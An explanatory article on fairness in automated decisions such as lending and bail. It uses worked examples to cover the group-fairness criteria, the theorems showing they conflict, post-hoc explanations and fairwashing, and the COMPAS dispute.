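# Fairness and explanation in automated decisions: conflicting definitions of fairness and the use of explanations to legitimise unjust systems

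## Automated decisions about people and how they are explained

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about individual people or advise the officials who make them. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, employers to pick applicants for interview, welfare offices to select claims for checking, and courts to help decide who awaits trial in jail. Most of these systems predict how likely a person is to default on a loan, do a job well or be arrested again. The predictions often differ between racial groups or between men and women, and researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have tried to define fairness for such systems. A separate line of research, explainable AI, builds tools that give reasons for a system's decisions. Its supporters often present these tools as a remedy for unfairness.

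### A refused loan and its reasons

A woman in the United States who is refused a loan might receive a letter based on a sample from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It tells the applicant that the lender's system gave points to each item in her application, that the point values come from the repayment histories of many earlier customers, and that her total was too low. It then gives reasons, which might be insufficient bank references, type of occupation and insufficient credit experience. A notice at the end adds that federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or, with limited exceptions, age.

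The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets out how a lender may choose the reasons it gives for denying credit. They must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The agency thinks that listing more than four would probably not help the applicant. It accepts a method that compares the applicant's scores with the averages of people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 25 points for bank references, 22 for occupation, 28 for credit experience and 31 for income, and the applicant got 10, 12, 20 and 30. Her shortfalls are 15, 10, 8 and 1, so the lender lists the first three items and omits income. The lender need not explain how or why an item counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

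Reasons of this kind show the applicant which items lowered her score most, and if the lender overlooked a bank reference, she can dispute it. But the calculation uses only her own numbers and averages over applicants from all groups together, so it doesn't compare women with men or Black applicants with white ones. The letter would be the same if the lender refused women twice as often as men, or made twice as many mistakes about them. Detecting such differences requires the decisions on thousands of applicants, along with their sex or race and some record of who repaid. Points for "type of occupation" may also bring sex into the score indirectly, since women and men are unevenly spread across occupations.

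### Score, threshold and error

A points system is a simple case of what statisticians call classification. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, breaks it into two steps. The first turns a person's data into a score. The lender fits a model to the records of past customers, whose repayment it already knows. The model is a formula or program that calculates the score from data such as income and credit history. In the ideal case, this risk score equals the share of people with the same data who default. A score of 20 per cent then means that about 20 in 100 such people default, but it doesn't show whether a particular applicant will.

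The second step compares the score with a threshold, which should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. If both kinds cost the same, the best threshold is one half. In lending, however, a lost loan costs far more than a good loan earns in interest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan assume a ratio of six to one for illustration. A loan to someone with default risk *p* then brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*) − 6*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A lender that maximises profit on these terms would refuse people with a 15 per cent risk, although 85 in 100 of them would repay. An applicant close to the threshold is refused as much because of where the lender set it as because of her own record, but the list of reasons does not cover the lender's choice.

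A prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. By convention, "positive" means that the system predicts the outcome in question. In lending, that outcome is usually default, so a positive is bad news for the applicant. In hiring, a positive often means a promising candidate, and this difference causes a good deal of confusion. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 loan applicants.

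| | Would default (100) | Would repay (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a risk, loan refused (250) | 70 true positives | 180 false positives |
| Not flagged, loan granted (750) | 30 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

The system flags 70 of the 100 people who would default, a true positive rate of 70 per cent. It also flags 180 of the 900 who would repay, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. Of the 250 people it flags, 70 would default, so its positive predictive value is 28 per cent. The same lender can be described as turning away only a fifth of good payers, or as a lender for which 72 per cent of the people refused would have repaid.

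A lender cannot fill in the top row, because the people it refuses never get the loan. Analysts therefore use substitutes. The US Federal Reserve data that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan examine cover credit scores and outcomes for 174,047 people in 2003. A bad outcome in these data is a payment at least 90 days late on any account, a new collection account or a public record item. The "true" outcomes in such a table depend partly on how a bad outcome is defined, and a different definition would move people from one column to the other.

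### Protected attributes, proxies and base rates

A protected attribute is a trait such as race or sex on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. Leaving it out of a model seldom prevents discrimination, because other inputs may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a lender's system that receives no data on skin colour but uses postcode to predict default, because people from one postcode often default in its training data. If postcode correlates with race, applicants' race still affects their scores. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a study of proxies in lending, adds surnames and occupations as possible proxies.

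A proxy can also consist of many inputs that each reveal little. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention that visits to Pinterest were slightly more common among American women than men. One such clue is almost useless for guessing a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains enough of them for a fairly accurate guess. If the modeller deletes sex from such data and fits the model again, its decisions may barely change because the remaining inputs still indicate sex.

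Deleting the proxies as well removes many inputs that bear on the decision for legitimate reasons, as occupation does on the stability of an income. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* cites the legal argument that withholding such inputs makes decisions less accurate for everyone. It is also hard to decide which inputs count as proxies. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, there is no settled way to measure how closely an input tracks a protected attribute, and under a definition that depends on the predicted outcome, the same input can be a proxy in one task but not in another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that policymakers may nonetheless expect firms to find and remove strong proxies.

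The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. If 10 in 100 applicants from one group would default and 20 in 100 from another, the base rates are 10 and 20 per cent. Such differences can reflect lower wages or smaller family savings, which may result from earlier discrimination. In the Federal Reserve data, the distribution of credit scores differed strongly by race. A gap in refusal rates may come from a prejudiced lender or from inequality that existed before anyone applied, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that statistics on scores, groups and outcomes cannot in general distinguish between these causes. Unequal base rates also make the formal tests of fairness conflict with one another.

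### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

How much an outsider can learn about a decision depends first on the model, and some models are simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prints one in full in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 factors that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The three rules can be understood without a separate tool to explain them. Any defendant can see that the first rule treats men and women differently and object to it, but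 writing the rule plainly does not remove that difference.

Other models are black boxes because they are too complicated for a person to follow or because their owners keep them secret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees. The bank has no list of point values to read from, but it must still give refused applicants some explanation. It can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision.

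There are three main kinds of explanation for automated decisions. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. A surrogate model is a simple model that analysts build to imitate the complex one and then show as its explanation. A counterfactual statement names a change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. Górski points out that some counterfactuals are of little help, because an applicant may be able to cancel a credit card but cannot become younger. Explanations of any kind can be local or global. A local explanation, such as the one in a refusal letter, covers a single decision, while a global one describes the model's general behaviour,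 for instance the weight it gives to income across all applicants.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations on principle. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be an equivalent model, and the lender could use it in place of the original. An explanation that is needed alongside the original must therefore be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases misrepresents it on the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in. The objection applies most strongly to surrogates, because a lender can check a counterfactual exactly by rerunning the model on the altered data. But even a correct counterfactual leaves out almost everything else about the model.

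Rudin recommends using readable models wherever the stakes are high, and reports never having seen a high-stakes application that required a black box. The evidence is strongest for data like those in the Florida example, which have a modest number of meaningful inputs. Rudin concedes that building readable models takes experts, whom many organisations lack, and that companies find it hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

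### Fair outcomes, fair procedures and the impression of fairness

The woman with the refusal letter might complain that the lender turns down too many women. That would be a complaint about outcome fairness, which concerns how decisions and errors are distributed across groups and which the formal criteria express in numbers. If she objected that the lender should never have scored her occupation, her complaint would be about procedural fairness, the fairness of how the decision was made. Perceived fairness is whether she and others feel that the lender treated them justly. Researchers study it by asking people, since lending records do not contain it.

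Automated decisions can be fair in their process but not their outcomes, or the reverse. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on one artificial and six real data sets that found both cases. The study defined a process as fair if similar people from two groups received similar feature attributions, and an outcome as fair if both groups received the favourable decision equally often. A fair process produced fair outcomes only when the data were unbiased. Models trained for equal outcomes on biased data achieved them by favouring the disadvantaged group, so similar people no longer received similar treatment. A lender with biased records may therefore have to choose between a fair process and equal outcomes.

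This notion of procedure is narrow because it covers only what happens inside the model. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) relays an objection from Alice Xiang and Deborah Raji, who argue that procedural fairness in the legal sense covers the whole system around the algorithm, including the rules that bind the decision-maker. On their view, the procedure would also include the refusal letter and any chance to contest it.

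In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a system may satisfy a formal criterion of fairness and still seem unjust to people, because they judge it by their own, often incomplete, understanding of how it works, and because they care about respectful treatment and adequate explanation. Their framework is at an early stage, and they have not yet tested it on data. Critics of explanation tools are more concerned with the opposite case, in which an unfair system seems fair. For example, a courteous letter with sensible reasons may leave an applicant satisfied with a lender that refuses her group far more often than others. Critics use the term "fairwashing" for promoting such a false impression of fairness.

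Much of the literature overlooks these distinctions. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and found that claims about the fairness benefits of explanations were often vague, and that some did not indicate which kind of fairness they meant. Assessing such a claim therefore requires asking which definition of fairness its author has in mind and whether explaining a decision changes the decision. The survey separates explanations that help people observe whether a model is fair from uses of explanation that aim to change the model. The applicant's letter gives her a little information about whether the model is fair, but the refusal stands until she gets an error corrected or the lender changes its model or threshold.

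## What the group-fairness criteria measure

Researchers usually test an automated system for group fairness by comparing some rate, such as the share of applicants it refuses, across groups. They disagree about which rate matters. The best-known criteria each require a different rate to be equal, and each has its own moral argument.

A hypothetical lender can illustrate all of the group-fairness criteria. It receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, flags the applicants it expects to pay late, and refuses them a loan.

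| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay late | 500 | 200 |
| Would pay on time | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged and refused | 400 | 160 |
| – would have paid late | 300 | 120 |
| – would have paid on time | 100 | 40 |
| Granted a loan | 600 | 840 |
| – pay late | 200 | 80 |
| – pay on time | 400 | 760 |

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, S is the risk score, D is the decision (1 for a refusal, 0 for a loan), and Y is the outcome (1 for someone who would pay late, 0 for someone who would pay on time). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of a refusal among members of group A.

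### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender refuses 40 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B, so it fails the criterion. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that the criterion is attractive because, when it holds, a decision gives no clue to the person's group. Here a refusal is a strong clue, because 400 of the 560 refusals, or 71 per cent, go to group A, which supplied only half of the applicants. The criterion also catches discrimination by proxy, since it depends only on the final decisions and not on which inputs produced them.

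The case for demographic parity is strongest if one assumes that the groups do not really differ in the trait being judged, or that any difference comes from past injustice. *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a 2021 survey, traces the criterion to an assumption of this kind and contrasts it with criteria that compare errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law or an institution's own policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

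Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect prediction. A lender that knew exactly who would pay late would refuse 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, which would violate demographic parity. If the lender instead kept its current total of 560 refusals but split them evenly between the groups, it would have to refuse 120 more people in group B. Only 80 of the people it now accepts there would pay late, so at least 40 of the new refusals would go to people who would have paid on time.

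Demographic parity also doesn't constrain who gets the loans within each group. A lender could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. Hardt and colleagues think this can easily happen when the lender has little data on the second group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a minority so that their poor results will seem to justify excluding the minority later. They report that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

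### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have long used a looser test based on the ratio between groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. Under the federal guidelines on hiring procedures quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule covers hiring, but the same calculation can be applied to loans. The lender accepts 60 per cent of group A and 84 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold. To meet it, the lender would have to make at least 672 loans in group A instead of 600.

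The ratio can mislead in small samples. If an employer picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1. The guidelines therefore make an exception for differences that rest on small numbers or lack statistical significance. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the result also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. A bank that accepts 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.98, yet it refuses the second group twice as often.

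*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the main US legal test for adverse impact. Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists who treat it this way have misunderstood the law. US disparate impact law covers practices that harm a protected group without any intent to discriminate. According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with few resources use the ratio as a rule of thumb outside court, while judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), an employer can defend a disparity by showing that its procedure is valid and that the business needs it, and the plaintiff may reply with an alternative that has less adverse impact at little extra cost.

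The guidelines compare every group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but the version of the rule common in fairness software compares a minority with the majority. The two calculations differ whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, has sent a plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect, though no final rule had appeared at the time of its report. The EEOC has said that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

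### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people who have the same outcome. Their criterion of equal opportunity requires that people who would pay on time have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(D = 0 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 0, G = B)

In group A, 400 of the 500 punctual payers get a loan, which is 80 per cent. In group B, 760 of 800 do, which is 95 per cent, so the lender fails. Equal opportunity places no condition on people who would pay late. Equalized odds adds one, so that the chance of refusal must be the same for late payers in both groups and for punctual payers in both groups:

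P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, which are 60 per cent in both groups. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, which are 20 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, so the lender fails this criterion too.

Many authors define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, which works when "positive" means a good outcome. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing* uses this definition for hiring, where being selected is the favourable decision. If a lender codes late payment as the positive outcome, the same formula compares how often late payers are correctly identified in each group. The lender could find no gap and report equal opportunity, even though it refuses punctual payers four times as often in group A as in group B.

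The moral argument for these criteria starts from the 100 punctual payers in group A whom the lender refuses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that if people in two groups go on to behave alike, those in one group have done nothing to deserve consistently worse scores. Chouldechova shows how a gap in error rates becomes a gap in penalties. If a simple policy imposes one penalty on flagged people and a smaller one on everybody else, the average penalty for people without the predicted outcome differs between groups. That difference equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a refusal costs an applicant $1,000 because she must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, punctual payers in group A lose on average $1,000 × (0.20 − 0.05), or $150, more than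 those in group B.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to predict better. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and the group's good payers then suffer. Under equal opportunity, the lender must give them the same chance of a loan as good payers in other groups, even if that means lending to more people who default. The lender therefore bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce that cost by collecting better data.

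The study tested the idea on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Its imaginary lender made money on a loan only if the borrower's risk of default was below 18 per cent. The study calculated the highest profit the lender could make under each criterion, as a share of its profit with no constraint.

| Rule for granting loans | Share of maximum profit |
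|---|---|
| One score threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removed this gap by setting a separate threshold for each race. One threshold per race could not equalise both error rates, so equalized odds used two, with a lottery for applicants who fell between them. Equalized odds cost the lender more because the scores predicted default most accurately for white applicants, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. It achieved equality partly by making it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan.

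Real systems rarely satisfy any criterion exactly, so analysts usually report the size of the disparity. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, trained four kinds of model to predict high incomes from US census data. The share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000 differed between women and men by 16 or 17 percentage points, but the false positive rates differed by only 6. Someone could therefore describe the same models as nearly fair or very unfair by choosing which criterion to report.

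### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

The criteria so far start from how people would behave and ask how the lender treats them. Predictive parity starts from the decision. Among the people whom the lender refuses, the same share must be late payers in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The lender passes this test because 75 per cent of refusals are correct in both groups (300 of 400 in group A and 120 of 160 in group B). Defenders of the criterion want refusals to rest on equally strong evidence in each group. If only half of the refused applicants in group A would have paid late, against three-quarters in group B, the lender would be refusing people in group A on weaker evidence. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used predictive parity to defend that system against a charge of racial bias.

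Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every level of the risk score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version of calibration in which the share must also equal the score, so in each group, 20 per cent of the people with a score of 20 per cent must pay late. They argue that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B paid late at the same score, a loan officer who knew this would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently. Chouldechova notes that calibration has long been an accepted standard for educational and psychological tests.

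A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the lender applies a threshold. Suppose the lender refuses 400 people in each of two groups, and correctly scores each person's chance of paying late at either 60 or 90 per cent. In the first group, 300 people score 90 per cent and 100 score 60 per cent, so 330 would pay late, or 82.5 per cent. In the second, 100 score 90 per cent and 300 score 60 per cent, so 270 would pay late, or 67.5 per cent. Predictive parity does not guarantee calibration either. If we treat the original lender's flag as a score with two values, flagged people pay late at the same rate in both groups, but a third of the unflagged people in group A pay late, against about a tenth in group B.

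Calibration alone offers weak protection. In the original example, a lender could ignore differences between individuals and give everyone in group A a score of 50 per cent and everyone in group B a score of 20 per cent. Both scores would be correct on average, so the lender would pass even the strict version of the test. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it would then refuse everyone in group A, including 500 people who would pay on time, and nobody in group B. Hardt and colleagues make the related objection that the most accurate possible score using race as an input is automatically calibrated, so passing the test may show only that the lender has made full use of race.

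### Groups within groups

A system can satisfy a criterion for every group that an auditor checks and violate it for a smaller group inside them. Suppose another lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women in each of groups A and B, and refuses the following numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 50 | 60 of 200 |
| Group B | 50 | 10 | 60 of 200 |
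| Total refused | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | |

A lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants in group A, and the same share of group B, of men and of women. An auditor who tests each attribute separately finds no disparity, yet the lender refuses half of the women in group A and a tenth of the men in that group.

Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups, and Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm could exploit this. In one of their examples, an advertiser must show an advertisement equally often to people with and without HIV, but is mainly interested in people who have developed AIDS. It can meet the requirement and still show the advertisement mostly to those HIV-positive people who have AIDS.

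An auditor can also test combinations of attributes, but the groups soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination, too few to reliably estimate how often the lender refuses people like them.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

None of the group criteria measure how a system reaches its decisions. They use only the person's group, the decision or score and, except for demographic parity, the outcome. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two imaginary credit scores. The first combines an applicant's financial activity with information that indicates race, such as the language spoken at home. The second uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs on average between races. Many people would call the first score racial profiling and find the second less objectionable.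 However, Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that race, score and repayment are related in the same way in both cases. Any test based only on these three variables therefore gives the same result for both scores, and both fail equalized odds. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues regard a failed test as grounds for further investigation and do not treat a pass as proof of fairness.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, compares people instead of groups. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

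D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *x* and *y* are two applicants, and M(x) gives the chances of each possible decision for *x*. The function *d* measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D measures how different their chances are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent. An ordinary threshold violates this rule, because two almost identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. The lender would need a lottery near the threshold to make the chances change gradually.

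Individual fairness can fail where group fairness holds. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which the selection rate is 0.33 for both men and women, but some candidates get worse predictions than others with similar qualifications. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) explains how the reverse can happen when predicting which students will drop out. Treating similar students alike produces equal prediction rates for men and women only if both groups are equally likely to drop out. Dwork and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest a compromise for affirmative action, in which the decision-maker imposes demographic parity between groups and still treats similar people alike within each group, but relaxes that requirement across groups.

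Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. Two applicants with equal incomes may look alike to one lender and different to another that also considers family wealth. Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They admit that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) still requires someone to judge similarity, but only for a small random sample of pairs. It gives a weaker guarantee in return, which is that the system treats similar subpopulations similarly.

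Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a counterpart, whom *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes as the person she would have been if her protected attribute had been different. A decision is fair if it would have been the same for both. The counterfactual explanations used for refused loans are similar, but they identify a change to an input, such as debt, that would have led to a different decision. To test whether a refusal was counterfactually fair with respect to sex, an analyst needs a causal model of how sex affects the other inputs. Changing only the entry for sex on the application form is not enough, because if the applicant had been a man, she might also have had a different occupation and a higher salary. The data alone seldom show which model is right, and two analysts with different models may disagree about whether the same refusal was fair.

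"Fairness through unawareness" means leaving out the protected attribute, which avoids all these calculations. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* rejects this approach as too permissive because proxies for the attribute remain.

### Errors in the outcome records

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare predictions with what people actually did, but in practice analysts rely on records, which may be wrong. Chouldechova raises this problem for predictions of reoffending, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but the data show only who gets caught. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the fairness tests can give the wrong answer.

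Consider two districts with 1,000 people each. In both, 300 people commit a crime, but the police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 200 offenders there, against 100 in the second. Suppose a system flags exactly the people who are arrested. It makes no errors according to the arrest records, so it passes all four tests. Yet it flags two-thirds of the offenders in the first district and only a third in the second.

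A system that correctly flagged all 300 offenders in each district would look worse. Measured against arrests, its positive predictive value would be 67 per cent in the first district and 33 per cent in the second, and its false positive rates would be 12.5 and 22 per cent. An auditor might conclude that it was biased against the second district, although every person it flagged had committed a crime. Demographic parity does not use the records, so testing for it would give the right result for both systems. This holds only because people in the two districts offend at the same rate. If the rates differed, the accurate system would fail the test.

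Loan data have a similar weakness even when every entry is correct, because the results depend on what counts as a default. In the data that Hardt and colleagues used, people counted as defaulting if they were seriously late on any of their accounts. At the score that lenders commonly require for their best rates, 18 per cent of people had defaulted in this sense, but the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2 per cent. A lender could therefore equalise the chance of getting a loan across groups for people who keep up with all their debts, but not for people who would have repaid the loan they asked for.

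## Why the criteria conflict

In the loan example, the lender's true positive rate and positive predictive value are the same for both groups, but its false positive rate is four times as high for group A. The lender cannot equalise the false positive rates while keeping the other two measures equal, because half of group A would pay late but only a fifth of group B would. Such conflicts arise almost whenever base rates differ between groups, and they explain a long public dispute about whether the COMPAS risk score is racially biased.

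### One equation for three rates

Chouldechova derived an equation that ties together a group's base rate, false positive rate (FPR), true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV). Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Of these, pN would pay late and (1 − p)N would pay on time. The lender correctly flags TPR × pN late payers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N punctual ones. The PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so the number of wrong flags for each correct one is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The two ways of counting must agree:

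[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

The group's size N cancels out. Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the lender, the last two factors are the same in both groups. A PPV of 75 per cent means one wrong refusal for every three correct ones, so the second factor is 1/3. The third, the TPR, is 0.6. The first factor, the odds of paying late, is 1 in group A (0.5/0.5) and 1/4 in group B (0.2/0.8). The false positive rates are therefore 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20 per cent and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5 per cent. Group A's rate of wrongful refusals is four times group B's because its odds of paying late are four times as high.

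Suppose the lender uses better data on group A to cut its false positive rate there to 5 per cent, while still refusing 300 of the 500 late payers. It now wrongly refuses 25 people in group A instead of 100. Of its 325 refusals, 300 are correct, so the PPV rises to about 92 per cent, against 75 per cent in group B. The two groups now have equal error rates, but the lender refuses people in group B on weaker evidence.

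The lender could instead keep the PPV at 75 per cent and reach a false positive rate of 5 per cent by refusing only 100 people in group A, 75 of them late payers. But it would then catch 15 per cent of late payers in that group, compared with 60 per cent in group B. At least one of the three rates must differ between the groups. The only useful exception is a lender that never refuses a punctual payer, because its false positive rate is zero and its PPV is 100 per cent in every group, whatever the base rates.

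Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The share of a group that the lender refuses is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If TPR and FPR are the same in each group but the base rate p is not, the shares can match only if TPR equals FPR. The lender would then refuse punctual payers as often as late ones, so it would do no better than drawing lots. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that satisfying both criteria with unequal base rates amounts to random selection.

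Adding more criteria does not resolve the conflict. Earlier results each concern a fixed combination of criteria, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends them to every finite checklist. It also shows that if base rates differ between groups, removing group information from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing that could predict the outcome.

### The theorem for risk scores

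Chouldechova's equation covers yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for risk scores, which involves three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group in the strict sense, so that each score equals the share who pay late.
- Punctual payers have the same average score in both groups.
- Late payers have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

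The proof starts from the fact that calibration fixes the sum of the scores. If 100 people each score 20 per cent, their scores add up to 20, and 20 of them pay late. Adding up over all the scores, a group's total must equal its number of late payers, so its average score must equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of punctual payers and y the average score of late payers. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

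In group A this becomes x = 1 − y, and in group B it becomes x = (1 − y)/4. If late payers average 60 per cent in both groups, punctual payers must average 40 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. Both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, so every late payer scores 100 per cent and every punctual payer scores zero. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and the groups can share any values of x and y that satisfy them. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would achieve this, but such a score is useless for choosing between applicants.

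The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a loan officer or by software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* examines a compromise in which scores stay calibrated and only one error rate, such as the false negative rate, must be equal across groups. This is possible, but the result is no better than randomising some of an existing system's predictions.

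*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the positive predictive values are fairly close, at 73.1 and 68.5 per cent. The false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 per cent, so people without the predicted outcome are almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. The score misses 28.2 per cent of people with the outcome in the first group and 52.6 per cent in the second.

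### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent were matched wrongly. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS's developer labels medium or high risk.

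| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| True positive rate | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants.

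Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, analysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed to the last row of the table, where a flag is about equally reliable for both races. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, it argued that the gap in error rates was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

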